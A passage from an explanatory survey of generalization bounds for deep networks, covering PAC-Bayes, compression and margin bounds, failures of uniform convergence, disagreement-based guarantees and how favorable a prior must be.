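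Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, applied this idea to a language model with 4 billion weights. They first trained a teacher in the usual way, by rewarding the pretrained model for answers that passed an automatic check, such as correct solutions to math problems. Then they trained a student to imitate the teacher, changing the pretrained weights only through a very small set of adjustable numbers, which they rounded to five levels. The student's update was on average about 15,000 times more compressible than the teacher's, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

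The generated answers were also random, which made the proof harder. Treating each answer as a fixed function of the question and of random numbers drawn in advance solved this, because the usual argument then applies to the question and the random numbers together. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy exceeded the pretrained model's accuracy by 9–51% and was within 6–11% of the student's measured accuracy.

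These are the tightest compression bounds for a model that people might use, but like bounds with data-dependent priors, they cover only the last stage of learning. The KL term still measures real learning, since the pretrained model was much less accurate than the student. The theorem also requires that the pretrained model not depend on the questions used for the update. This is hard to check when the questions come from public collections, which may have been in the pretraining data.

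### Why are the codes short?

Compression bounds show that a network with a short code and a low training error must generalize, but they do not explain why training produces such a network. Zhou and colleagues describe it as an open question which properties of deep networks allow so many of their weights to be removed. Lotfi and colleagues point to the structure in real images and labels, which a network can capture in fewer bits than it would need to store the labels. Their tests with shuffled pixels and labels support this explanation. However, structure in the data only makes a short code possible, and a network with enough weights could also fit the same images in a way that has no short code.

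Lotfi and colleagues also do not claim that a network without a short code will generalize badly. The known codes are too long to explain most of ordinary networks' accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best bound on test error without outside data is 58.2%, while Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network had a test error of 14%.

The noise stability that Arora and colleagues measured may link training to compressibility. Layers with random weights have little noise stability, but it increases greatly during training, especially in the later layers. It was also greater in a network trained on real labels than in one trained on shuffled labels. Both the test error and their bound continued to improve after the training error had almost reached zero, which suggests that SGD keeps moving toward more compressible solutions. They measured this effect but left deriving it from the training algorithm to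 further research.

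## Do the bounds apply to the network that was actually trained?

Most people use the trained network itself, not a compressed version of it or an average over Q. Proving a guarantee for that network requires a further argument, because a low average risk under Q does not bound the risk of the network at Q's center.

Suppose Q is a normal distribution around the trained weights, and one weight decides how the network behaves. If this weight is within 0.01 standard deviations of its trained value, the network is right on the training inputs and wrong on every other input. Otherwise, it is right on every input. About 0.8% of the networks drawn from Q are wrong outside the training set, so the average risk is 0.8% and the average training error is zero. The trained network also has zero training error, but its risk is 100%. A PAC-Bayes bound of a few percent would hold for the average risk over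 Q but not for the risk of the trained network.

Real networks behave better than this, and Dziugaite and Roy's networks were more accurate without the noise. But we know this from the test images, not from the theorem.

For linear classifiers, which output the sign of a weighted sum, the risk of the trained classifier is at most twice the average risk under symmetric noise on its weights. If the trained classifier errs on an input, its sum has the wrong sign, and the noise leaves the sign wrong at least half the time. This argument fails for networks with hidden layers, where symmetric noise on the weights can shift the output mostly in one direction.

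### Noise within the margin

The standard way to apply the bounds to the trained network uses the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. A negative margin means an error. If noise on the weights changes the scores by much less than the margin, the noisy network and the trained one predict the same class.

Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, turned this into a bound for the trained network. Choose a margin γ and center Q on the trained weights w. Suppose that, with probability at least 1/2, noise from Q changes every score by less than γ/4 on every possible input. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data,

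R(w) ≤ R̂_γ(w) + 4·√( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(6m/δ)) / (m − 1) ),

where R̂_γ(w) is the share of training examples on which the trained network's margin is at most γ. The proof has four steps:

1. Restrict Q to the noise that changes every score by less than γ/4. The margin then changes by less than γ/2.
2. If the trained network errs on a new input, every network in the restricted Q has a margin below γ/2 there. The risk of the trained network is therefore at most the average rate of such small margins.
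3. Apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to the restricted Q, counting a margin of γ/2 or less as an error. On the training data, every such error is an example on which the trained network has a margin of at most γ.
4. The restricted Q keeps at least half of Q's probability, so its KL divergence from P is at most 2·(KL(Q‖P) + 1).

It remains to find out how much noise the network tolerates. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. An error that noise introduces in one layer can grow by the spectral norm of each later layer, so the tolerable noise shrinks as the product of the spectral norms grows. With the same normal noise on every weight and P centered at zero, the bound on the gap is, up to a constant and a small confidence term,

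√( B²·L²·h·ln(Lh)·Π·Σ / (γ²·m) ).

Here L is the number of layers, h the width and B the largest length of an input. Π is the product of the layers' squared spectral norms. Σ adds up, over the layers, the sum of the squared weights divided by the squared spectral norm.

For two layers of weights and a width of 600, as in the smallest MNIST network, the constants in the proof give a KL divergence of about 36 million nats, or 650 per training image, if B²Π/γ² = 1 and Σ = 2. These values are close to the smallest for which the bound could be useful. The bound on the error is then about 10,000%, and it doubles for every layer with a spectral norm of 2 instead of 1. Neyshabur and colleagues acknowledge that Dziugaite and Roy's computed bound is much tighter.

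Later bounds of this type have also been far too loose to be useful. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, evaluated one based on weight norms and got a bound of about 3×10⁸ percent for a convolutional network on MNIST and 4×10²¹ percent for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10. Yi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds*, attribute part of the looseness to giving every weight the same noise. They choose the noise according to how strongly each weight affects the output, which gives formulas comparable to or tighter than earlier ones.

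### Bounds that grow with more data

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on different amounts of MNIST data, one example at a time, until 99% of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples m increased, the test error fell roughly as m^(−0.43), but the bound of Neyshabur and colleagues and a related one grew at least as fast as m^0.68. With ten times as much data, the test error fell by a factor of about 2.7 and the bounds grew by a factor of at least 4.8. Better constants would not fix this, because they would not change how the bounds scale with m.

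This happened because the weights' distance from their starting values grew at least as fast as m^0.4, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to m. The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches, but Nagarajan and Kolter suspected that the underlying method was at fault and built an example in which no bound of this kind can work.

### A classifier with a tiny error and no useful bound

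Their example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates, say two, and D noise coordinates. The signal is 2y·u, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The noise coordinates are independent normal variables with variance 32/D, so their squares add up to about 32. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step per example. The signal weights are then 2m·u, and the noise weights are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

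Let m = 100 and D = 100,000. Multiply the classifier's output by the correct label, so that a positive score means a correct answer. The scores are as follows, each with random variation of about ±1:

- On a new example, the signal contributes 4. The noise is unrelated to the learned noise weights and contributes about zero. The classifier errs only if the random variation is below −4, which happens on about 0.004% of new examples.
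- On a training example, the score is about 36. The example's own noise vector is part of the noise weights and adds 32.
- On a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, the score is about 4 − 32 = −28. The classifier gets every such example wrong.

The normal distribution is symmetric, so S′, the copy of the training set S with its noise reversed, is exactly as probable as S. This is why uniform convergence, a guarantee that holds for many predictors at once, fails. Nagarajan and Kolter considered the tightest possible version, which discards unusual datasets with total probability δ and keeps only the classifiers that training produces from the remaining datasets. The bound must then limit the difference between risk and empirical risk for each of these classifiers on each remaining dataset.

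If δ is at most 1/4, the remaining datasets include both S and S′ for at least half of all training sets S. The classifier trained on such an S has a risk of about 0.004% but misclassifies every point in S′, so the bound must be at least 99.99%. Restricting the class to classifiers with small weights, or with any other property that training produces, cannot help, because the class already contains only classifiers with these properties.

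Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network. The inputs were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the network had to tell the spheres apart. It had 100,000 hidden units and trained on m points, with m ranging from about 4,000 to 65,000. Its test error fell roughly as m^(−0.5). They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label. The network misclassified all of the moved points, although this dataset was as probable as the original. This evidence is experimental, whereas they proved the effect for the linear classifier.

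### The extension to PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds usually appear as one-sided limits on how far the risk exceeds the training error. But the kl in the theorem is also large when the training error is far above the risk, so the same argument applies to bounds for the trained network.

In simplified form, it works as follows for margin bounds. Let ε be the share of new inputs on which the trained classifier has a margin of at most γ. In the example, ε is about 0.15% for γ = 1. Apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to S′, with a Q around the classifier trained on S. The noise is too small to correct any of the classifier's mistakes on S′, so the error of Q there is 100%, counting small margins as errors. Its risk is at most ε. The theorem can hold only if

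(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/m ≥ kl(1‖ε) = ln(1/ε).

The left side depends on Q and P but not on the dataset, so it has the same value for S. With that value and zero training error on S, the exact bound is at least 1 − ε, or 99.8%.

Another common fix is to add the amounts by which noise changes the training error and the risk to the PAC-Bayes bound. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that bounds of this type cannot fall below about 22% in the linear example. This result is weaker, but 22% is still thousands of times the actual error.

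Nagarajan and Kolter's argument covers VC bounds, Rademacher bounds and these PAC-Bayes bounds, as long as they apply to the trained network itself. It also covers bounds whose value depends on the predictor. It would not cover a truly one-sided bound, though they knew of no easy way to obtain one from these tools. The argument leaves open whether uniform convergence works after training with explicit regularization such as weight decay.

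PAC-Bayes bounds can still be informative for stochastic networks, as the linear example shows. Suppose P and Q both draw the noise weights from a normal distribution with variance 32m/D, which matches the size of the trained weights. These 100,000 weights then add nothing to the KL divergence. Q and P differ only in the two signal weights, and if Q centers these on their trained values with moderate noise, the KL divergence is about 3.5 nats. This stochastic classifier errs on about 0.02% of inputs, and with 100 training examples and δ = 0.05 the exact bound is about 9%. The trained noise weights are as large as a typical draw from Q, but unlike such a draw they are fitted to the training data, and the average over Q doesn't reflect that fit.

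Setting the noise weights to zero also gives a classifier with a good bound, but no argument of this kind can extend that bound to the original classifier. Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured that SGD does something similar in deep networks, finding a decision boundary that is simple overall but has many tiny fluctuations near the training data. These fluctuations would barely affect the risk but would make uniform convergence fail. If so, bounds for compressed or stochastic networks might work because compressing or randomizing the network removes the fluctuations.

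### Uniform convergence for a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted that uniform convergence can fail for the trained predictor and applied it to a surrogate, a second predictor that behaves similarly but depends less on the training data. Averaged over training sets, the generalization gap of the trained predictor h equals the sum of three differences:

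[R(h) − R(Q)] + [R(Q) − R̂(Q)] + [R̂(Q) − R̂(h)],

where Q is the surrogate. Uniform convergence only has to limit the middle one.

They showed this on a problem modeled on Nagarajan and Kolter's. The inputs are strings of random bits, for example 100 bits long, and the label depends on whether at least half of the bits are 0. The classifier labels every string correctly except the mirror images of the training strings, in which every bit is flipped. With 1,000 training strings, its risk is at most 1,000/2^100. But the dataset made up of these mirror images is as probable as the training set, and the classifier mislabels all of it, so uniform convergence fails.

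The surrogate replaces the first k bits of every training string with fresh random bits for each prediction. This leaves the average risk unchanged. It also nearly removes the errors on the mirror images, because the random bits rarely reproduce the exact training string. According to their theorem, replacing 20 of the 100 bits limits the average gap to about 1.4%, and replacing 30 limits it to about 0.001%.

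They also treated linear regression with more weights than examples, where the predictor fits noisy labels exactly. The surrogate is fitted to the same inputs, but with the noise removed from their labels. Nobody could compute it from real data, but they used it to prove that the original predictor's risk approaches the lowest possible value under suitable conditions on the inputs.

Negrea and colleagues describe their method as splitting generalization into a part that uniform convergence explains and a part that it does not. The split is uninformative if the surrogate retains no information about the training set, because the middle difference then vanishes on average and the last one contains the entire gap. In both examples, they knew how the data arose and could choose what information to remove from the surrogate. For a trained image classifier, nobody knows in advance what to remove.

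### Randomness from the starting weights

Ordinary training is partly random even without noise on the weights, because the starting weights are random. In *Generalisation under gradient descent via deterministic PAC-Bayes*, Clerico, Farghly and colleagues (2022) used this randomness to bound the risk of the network from a single training run. P is the distribution of the starting weights, and Q is the distribution of the final weights when training starts from weights drawn from P. Their bound uses the value of ln(Q/P) at the network that training reached, instead of the KL divergence, which averages ln(Q/P) over networks drawn from Q. The bound holds with high probability over the data and the starting weights together.

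Q has no simple formula, but one can follow its density along the training path. In a valley of the training loss, gradient descent pulls nearby paths together, so the density rises. For training in infinitely small steps, the complexity term is

ln( p(w0)/p(w) ) + (total curvature, added up over training time),

where p is the density of the starting weights, w0 the start and w the end. Total curvature means the sum of the curvatures of the loss in all directions. Directions in which the loss is flat add nothing, as in the usual KL term.

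However, the term grows with training time. With steps of ordinary size, a direction with curvature c adds ln(1/(1 − ηc)) nats per step, where η is the learning rate. For ηc = 0.1 and 1,000 steps, this is 105 nats. About 360 such directions would bring the term to 38,100 nats, where a bound for the two-class MNIST problem reaches 50%. As training continues, all paths end in separate minima, Q shrinks to isolated points, and the bound becomes infinite.

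The theorem also requires a smooth loss along the path, small learning rates and a training length fixed in advance. Clerico and colleagues argue that the curvature term may stay moderate, since the loss of trained networks seems to curve strongly in only a few directions. They left testing how tight the bound is to further work.

### A formula without the network

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, present a bound that works for any trained network. To compute it, they divide the space of inputs and labels into regions and count the training examples in each. They report useful values for 30 ImageNet models, including an error bound of 30% for a network with 20% validation error.

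The theorem behind these numbers cannot be correct as stated. Apart from the largest possible loss, its formula uses only the network's training error and the counts, yet the theorem allows the network to depend on the training data. With 1.28 million images spread evenly over 200 regions, the formula limits the gap between training and test error to about 24 percentage points for every network, at 90% confidence. The Inception network that Zhang and colleagues trained on random ImageNet labels had a training error of 4.8%, so its test error should have been below 29%, but it was 99.9%. The proof appears to go wrong where it holds the model fixed and treats the training examples as independent draws, because they are no longer independent draws once the model has been fitted to them.

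### Measuring disagreement with a certified network

*Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network* (Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura, 2019) extends compression bounds to the original network by bounding how much it can differ from the compressed one on new inputs. Its examples assume that the weight matrices are close to low rank, which makes the networks easy to compress. Bazinet and colleagues point out that the result contains constants that can't be computed, so it gives no numerical guarantee.

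One can instead measure the difference on new inputs, and this requires no labels. Nagarajan (2021), in *Explaining generalization in deep learning*, had already moved from uniform convergence to estimating generalization with unlabeled data. Bazinet and colleagues use such data for a guarantee. If the trained network errs on an input, then either a second network errs there too or the two disagree. Therefore

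risk of the trained network ≤ risk of the second network + probability that they disagree.

Any valid bound can limit the risk of the second network. One can bound the other term, the rate at which the two networks disagree, by counting their disagreements on unlabeled examples that neither trained on, just as one counts errors to get a test-set bound. The method works for any architecture and training procedure.

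They applied it to a convolutional network with 0.50% test error on MNIST and an 18-layer network with 5.84% test error on CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they set aside about a fifth of the training images to measure disagreement. The table shows the resulting bounds on the trained networks' error, in percent, at 99% confidence.

| Bound for the second network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set bound, after training on a random subset | 1.79 | 17.36 |
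| Compression bound | 3.45 | 35.06 |
| Bound for a network that a few training examples determine | 3.90 | 57.13 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83 | 28.13 |

These bounds are far tighter than those based on weight norms. For comparison, when Bazinet and colleagues evaluated Than and Phan's formula with regions chosen on separate data, it gave error bounds of 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10, about the error of random guessing.

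The PAC-Bayes row depends on a data-dependent prior. For CIFAR-10, the researchers fitted P on 60% or 70% of the training data, and the KL divergence was only 1.6 nats. The stochastic network had a bound of 14.0%, and its disagreement with the trained network added the other 14 points. The compression row also depends on earlier training, since the code describes only a small update to a network already trained on part of the data. The best results come from a plain test-set bound on the second network.

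The images used to measure disagreement also had labels, and using them in a test-set bound on the CIFAR-10 network itself would have given about 6.5%, well below 17.36%. The method is therefore most useful when extra unlabeled data are much easier to get than labels. It can also compare two networks when neither has a useful bound of its own. For two language models, Bazinet and colleagues could guarantee that rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the error on product reviews by at most about 2 percentage points.

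## How much must the prior already favor good predictors?

The tightest PAC-Bayes bounds for networks use priors that already favor good predictors. These priors are either fitted to part of the data or chosen to favor networks with short codes. Picard-Weibel and colleagues proved that a PAC-Bayes bound cannot be low unless the prior favors good predictors, and calculated how strong that preference must be for one common form of the bound. Other researchers found easy learning problems in which no prior gives a useful bound, and proved that no bound can be tight for every source of data.

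### The best bound depends only on training errors under P

Most PAC-Bayes bounds depend on the posterior Q only through its average training error and its KL divergence from the prior P, and they increase with both. McAllester's, Maurer's and Catoni's bounds all have this form. Picard-Weibel and colleagues proved that, for such a bound with a given m and δ, the lowest value any Q can reach depends only on the distribution of training errors under P, meaning what share of P has 1% training error, what share has 2%, and so on.

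The proof starts with any Q and improves it. Suppose two predictors have the same training error, P gives each a probability of 1%, and Q gives them 3% and 1%. Together they add 0.03·ln 3 + 0.01·ln 1, or about 0.033 nats, to the KL divergence. If we change Q to give each of them 2%, the average training error stays the same and their contribution falls to 0.04·ln 2, or about 0.028 nats. By Jensen's inequality, evening out the ratio Q/P among predictors with equal training error never raises the KL divergence. The best Q therefore multiplies P by a factor that depends only on training error, as the Gibbs posterior does. Its KL divergence from P equals the KL divergence between the distributions of a single number, the training error, under Q and under P, however many weights the network has.

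This helps explain why the KL divergence need not grow with the size of the network. If a small network and a large one have the same distribution of training errors under their priors, their best bounds are equal. In experiments with data-dependent priors, the divergence could shrink as networks grew. Picard-Weibel and colleagues suggest that the larger networks already had lower errors after the first stage of training, so moving Q away from P brought less improvement. This explanation assumes that larger networks predict better, which they describe as observed but unexplained.

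For priors chosen without data, the KL divergence is expected to grow if the extra weights mostly make a random network worse. It did grow in the 2017 experiments, though slowly. The theorem covers the best possible Q, but those experiments used only normal distributions, so part of the growth may come from that restriction.

The theorem implies that, in the randomization test, the best bound can be lower for real labels than for random ones only if P gives more probability to networks that fit the real labels. The 2017 bound of 16.1% shows how strong this preference can be. The stochastic network misclassified at most 2.8% of the training images on average, so at least half of the networks drawn from Q misclassified at most 5.6%. Grouping networks by whether they meet this standard cannot increase the KL divergence, which was 5,144 nats, so those that meet it make up at least e^(−10,290)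 of P. With random labels, a network fixed in advance would meet the standard with probability at most e^(−26,250), so the networks that meet it would on average make up no more than that fraction of P.

Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that P is more than a tool for calculation. The theorem does not require anyone to believe in P, but someone who expects a useful bound is assuming that P favors good predictors.

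### What a guarantee of 1.5% requires

How much of P must good predictors occupy? Picard-Weibel and colleagues worked this out for Catoni's linear bound. Let G be the error rate we want to guarantee, and call a predictor good if its training error is below some level r. Let p be the share of good predictors in P. The derivation has three steps:

1. Make P as favorable as possible without changing p. Lower the training error of every good predictor to 0 and that of every other predictor to r. They proved that lowering training errors in this way can only lower the best bound.
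2. Insert the Gibbs posterior for this simplified prior. If λ·r is large, where λ is the parameter in Catoni's bound, the other predictors hardly matter, and the lowest bound is (ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λ/(8m).
3. Choose the λ that allows the smallest p, which is λ = 4mG. The bound can then reach G only if ln(1/p) is at most 2mG² − ln(1/δ).

For G = 1.5%, m = 60,000 and δ = 0.035, the limit is 27 − 3.35, or about 23.6 nats, so p must be more than 5.3×10⁻¹¹. Their theorem, which holds for every λ, lowers this threshold by a factor of ten to make the argument rigorous. Under the theorem, P must put more than 5.3×10⁻¹² of its probability on predictors with less than about 1.67% training error (1.65% in the paper). Their numerical calculations suggest a stricter condition, with more than 5.3×10⁻¹¹ on predictors below 1% training error.

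These shares look tiny, but Picard-Weibel and colleagues compare them with what an uninformed prior could achieve on ten-class MNIST. If P guesses the label of every image independently, the chance of misclassifying less than 1.65% of them is below 10^(−50,000). If P instead separates the ten digits perfectly but assigns the ten names to the groups at random, good predictors make up 2.8×10⁻⁷ of P, which is enough. If P sorts the images into 20 pure clusters and labels each at random, the share is 1.9×10⁻²⁰, which is too small, even though such a prior would encode nearly everything about the digits except their names.

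The last comparison depends heavily on how loose Catoni's linear bound is. The table shows the guarantees that the linear bound and the exact kl form would give for the three priors, with δ = 0.035 and the best λ.

| Prior for ten-class MNIST | Share of P below 1.65% training error | Catoni's linear bound | Exact kl form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses every image independently | below 10^(−50,000) | about 90% | about 90% |
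| Ten perfect groups, random names | 2.8×10⁻⁷ | 1.2% | 0.04% |
| Twenty pure clusters, random labels | 1.9×10⁻²⁰ | 2.0% | 0.09% |

With the exact form, the 20-cluster prior gives a strong guarantee. If Q makes no training errors, a KL divergence of about 897 nats is low enough for a bound of 1.5%, so it is enough for P to put about 10^(−390) of its probability on perfect predictors. The linear bound needs a much more favorable prior because its last term, λ/(8m), is sized for errors as noisy as tosses of a fair coin. Even a prior that contained only perfect predictors could not bring the linear bound below 0.53% here, while the exact form would give 0.02%.

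Picard-Weibel and colleagues acknowledge that tighter bounds would loosen the requirements, and they leave this to further work. They also prove only necessary conditions, so a prior that meets their threshold may still give a poor bound. The requirement of one part in 200 billion is specific to Catoni's bound, but the qualitative conclusion still holds under the other formula, because 10^(−390) is vastly more than the 10^(−50,000) from random guessing.

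The theorem does not cover PAC-Bayes bounds that use more than the average training error, such as the variance of the losses, and can therefore distinguish between priors with the same distribution of training errors. Picard-Weibel and colleagues see such bounds as a way to build more knowledge about generalization into the theory.

### An easy problem that no prior can handle

The penalty for choosing P in advance can be arbitrarily large. *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (Livni and Moran, 2020) showed this for one of the simplest classes in learning theory. The inputs are whole numbers, and each predictor outputs −1 for numbers up to some threshold k and +1 for larger numbers. The task is to learn k from labeled examples.

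This is easy for any method that picks a threshold consistent with the examples. The learned threshold can be far off only if no example fell between it and the true one. If the region between them contains more than a quarter of the probability, 50 examples will almost certainly include one from that region. Fewer than 50 examples are therefore enough for a risk of at most 25% with 99% confidence, no matter how many thresholds there are.

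Livni and Moran proved that for any number of examples m, any learning algorithm that turns the examples into a distribution Q, and any number N, however large, there is a source of data, labeled without error by some threshold, with the following property. For every prior P, with probability at least 1/16 over the sample, either KL(Q‖P) is greater than N or the risk of Q is greater than 1/4. If the algorithm has a risk of at most 1/4 on 99% of samples, the KL divergence must therefore exceed N on at least 5% of samples.

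The result holds even when the algorithm may output any distribution over any predictors, including ones that are not thresholds, and P may depend on the data distribution, which nobody knows in practice.

No single data source is hard for every algorithm, so the proof must construct a hard one for each. If the distribution of inputs were known beforehand, one could pick a short list of thresholds that approximates all the others, let P be uniform over the list, and choose a Q supported on it. The KL divergence would then be at most the logarithm of the list's length, about ln(1/ε) for an error of ε.

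#### Why the KL divergence explodes

Suppose an algorithm places its threshold at the largest example labeled −1, and the inputs are spread evenly over the numbers from 1 to n. The location of that example varies from sample to sample over roughly n/m numbers. P was fixed before the sample, so it can't give a high probability to all of these locations, and for a typical one the KL divergence is at least about ln(n/m). The divergence grows without limit as n grows, while the risk stays the same.

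An algorithm might try to avoid this by adding noise or by preferring round numbers. The general proof rules out such tricks in three steps:

1. Ramsey theory, the study of patterns that must appear in any large enough structure, shows that every algorithm behaves regularly on some subset of the numbers. On this subset, its output depends almost entirely on the order and the labels of the examples, not on their actual values.
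2. Spread the inputs evenly over the subset and put the true threshold in the middle. A successful algorithm must output mostly −1 on the left and mostly +1 on the right, so its probability of +1 has to jump somewhere. Because only the order matters, the jump happens at one of the examples and moves along with it.
3. Someone who draws a few predictors from Q can locate the jump by binary search, which reveals the position of that example. Draws from P cannot reveal it, because P was fixed before the example. The KL divergence therefore grows almost as fast as the logarithm of the number of possible positions.

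#### How far the result reaches

According to the NeurIPS meta-review of *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* (2020), reviewers objected that Livni and Moran had not used the tightest PAC-Bayes bound and that a one-dimensional problem has little practical interest. Livni and Moran answered that the sharper kl form can fail too, which is plausible since the KL divergence is unbounded. They added that the result covers any class that contains the thresholds, such as linear classifiers in any number of dimensions.

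*The Bayesian Stability Zoo* (2023) extends the result to every class with infinite Littlestone dimension. This dimension measures how many mistakes an opponent can force on someone who predicts labels one at a time and learns the correct answer after each. For thresholds on the numbers from 1 to n, the opponent can keep asking about the middle of the remaining range and force about log₂ n mistakes. Any class with infinite Littlestone dimension contains arbitrarily long lists of thresholds, so the result for thresholds applies to it too.

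The result is weak for problems of realistic size. Livni and Moran call its mild dependence on n perhaps its biggest caveat. The regular subset in step 1 may be far smaller than the full range, and their proof guarantees a large one only if n is a tower of exponentials about m levels high. They prove that the number of examples must grow at least like log* n, the number of times one must take the logarithm of n before it falls to 1 or below. For n = 2^64, the number of values a 64-bit integer can take, log* n is 5.

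Let P be uniform over all 2^64 possible 64-bit thresholds, and let Q be the single consistent threshold that training picks. The KL divergence is 44 nats, and with 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05 the exact bound is 5.0%. The direct argument about missed regions gives 0.4%, so the PAC-Bayes bound is loose but far from vacuous. The theorem rules out a universal PAC-Bayes account of why learning works, but it doesn't show that the bounds fail for any particular network on a computer, where the number of predictors is finite.

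#### A prior that sees a second sample

Grünwald, Steinke and Zakynthinou (2021), in *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information*, removed the obstacle by letting P depend on more data. Each of the m training examples is paired with one from a second sample of the same size. P may depend on all 2m examples, and the bound remains valid because P must not depend on which member of each pair belongs to the training set.

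For thresholds, only the order of the 2m examples now matters, not the size of the range. With a suitable consistent learning rule, the KL divergence is at most ln(2m), or about 7.6 nats when m = 1,000. Alquier regards this as a solution to Livni and Moran's problem.

Letting P depend on the pairs helps less with large networks. For a class of VC dimension d, it limits the KL divergence to d·ln(2m), which gives the classical VC bound, and that bound is vacuous for such networks. A suitable P can also make the KL divergence finite for a deterministic network with continuous weights. Once the pairs are known, there are only 2^m possible training sets, so a deterministic algorithm has at most 2^m possible outputs, and P can be uniform over them. The KL divergence is then at most m·ln 2, which is finite but too large to give a useful guarantee.

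### No bound is tight for every data source

Another kind of bound might not need a favorable prior. Gastpar and colleagues showed in 2023 that the training set and the learned predictor alone are not enough to estimate risk accurately. Knowing the training algorithm sometimes helps. For example, if an algorithm ignores the data and always outputs the same predictor, its training error is an excellent estimate of its risk. But they also proved that, for algorithms that learn something, there is a trade-off between how well the algorithm learns and how accurately its risk can be estimated.

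In their main example, each input is a list of d numbers from 0 to 10. Its label is the remainder after multiplying each number by its own secret coefficient, also from 0 to 10, adding up the products, and dividing by 11. Any two different lists of coefficients give the same label on only 1 in 11 inputs, so a learner that picks the wrong list errs on about 91% of inputs.

The learner sees m examples, fewer than d, so the data can't determine the coefficients and the learner needs a bias. Suppose it favors lists in which every coefficient after the first m is zero, and outputs such a list whenever one fits the data. If the true list is one of these, the learner usually finds it and has zero risk. Otherwise, some favored list usually still fits the examples, and the risk is 91%. In both cases the training error is zero and the examples look alike.

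Gastpar and colleagues proved that every estimate of this learner's risk is off by at least 0.45 with probability above 0.4, averaged over the data sources they consider. This holds even if the estimate uses a complete description of the algorithm. Guessing at random between the two possible risks would be almost as accurate as the best estimate.

A PAC-Bayes bound behaves as this theorem requires. If P is uniform over the 11^m favorites, the KL divergence is m·ln 11, so the exact bound is at least 1 − 1/11, or 91%, even when the learner has found the truth. This P is too broad to guarantee low error, although its bias toward the favorites is strong enough for learning. A much narrower P, concentrated on a few of the favorites, could give a low bound.

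Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe more generally which algorithms have this problem in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* Suppose an algorithm always outputs a predictor that fits the data from some favored set, and any two predictors in this set agree on only about half of all inputs. If the set is large enough, every estimate of the risk is off by about 1/4 or more with probability at least 0.16, again averaged over data sources. Such an algorithm is unstable, since a few examples can switch it to an unrelated predictor. Conversely, Gastpar and colleagues proved that a tight bound exists if removing some of the examples hardly changes an algorithm's loss on the data sources in question.

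These theorems concern averages over many data sources, so a bound can still be tight for one network on MNIST. Gastpar and colleagues point out that one can often check this directly. They acknowledge that other researchers may consider uniform tightness unimportant, and they advise researchers to state explicitly the assumptions that a tight bound needs.

### Does naming the bias explain anything?

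Defenders of PAC-Bayes bounds can accept all this and use it to support the bounds. A learner with more possible predictors than the data can distinguish must favor some of them to predict anything new. In the remainder example, the full explanation of the learner's success is that the true coefficients are among those it favors. No bound computed from the data alone could supply this fact. If every explanation of generalization has to include a bias, then PAC-Bayes bounds may have the right form, because they require someone to write the bias down as P before seeing the data.

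This reply answers the complaint that PAC-Bayes bounds need a favorable prior. Any guarantee that is low for real labels and valid for random ones must differ between the two cases, so the need comes from the learning problem. A low bound is also evidence that the prior's bias suits the data. The 2017 result shows that a distribution centered on random starting weights gives far more probability to networks that fit real digits than to networks that fit random labels, which nobody could have known without finding a suitable Q.

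But the first theorem in this section shows that the bound's best value depends only on the distribution of training errors under P. Two priors with the same distribution therefore give the same best value, even if they favor good predictors for entirely different reasons. The bound can confirm that P favors good predictors, but any explanation of what those predictors have in common has to come from the description of P.

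A prior fitted to half of the training data favors networks close to one that already predicts well, so describing the prior this way only restates what needs explaining. A prior that favors short codes instead relies on a property that makes sense for any dataset, and Lotfi and colleagues could test it by shuffling pixels. Picard-Weibel and colleagues accept that such a prior must give enough probability to good predictors, but they credit the insight to compression, not to PAC-Bayes theory. This seems partly unfair, because the PAC-Bayes theorem connects a short code to a low risk. Still, the theorem would apply just as well to a prior based on any other property.

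The threshold problem shows that P also cannot express every bias. A learner that picks consistent thresholds is biased toward labelings that change only once along the number line. This bias fully explains its success, and a VC bound turns it into a guarantee. Yet no prior fixed before the sample yields a useful bound for all ranges of numbers. Livni and Moran describe such learners as not biased in the PAC-Bayes sense, so an algorithm may generalize for a simple reason that its KL divergence does not reflect.

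A bound describes the bias of the prior P, but the trained network predicts well because of the bias of the training method. A low bound doesn't show that the two biases match, since it would be equally low if training had reached the same network by luck.

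## Does the favorable prior come from the architecture or from training?

Many settings of a network's weights can fit its training data, so a network that predicts well must have been steered toward the good ones. This preference could exist before training starts, if most of the settings that fit the data also predict well. It could also come from gradient descent, if most of them predict badly and training finds the exceptions. A PAC-Bayes bound whose prior P draws weights at random includes the cause of generalization in the first case but not in the second.

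### From random weights to random functions

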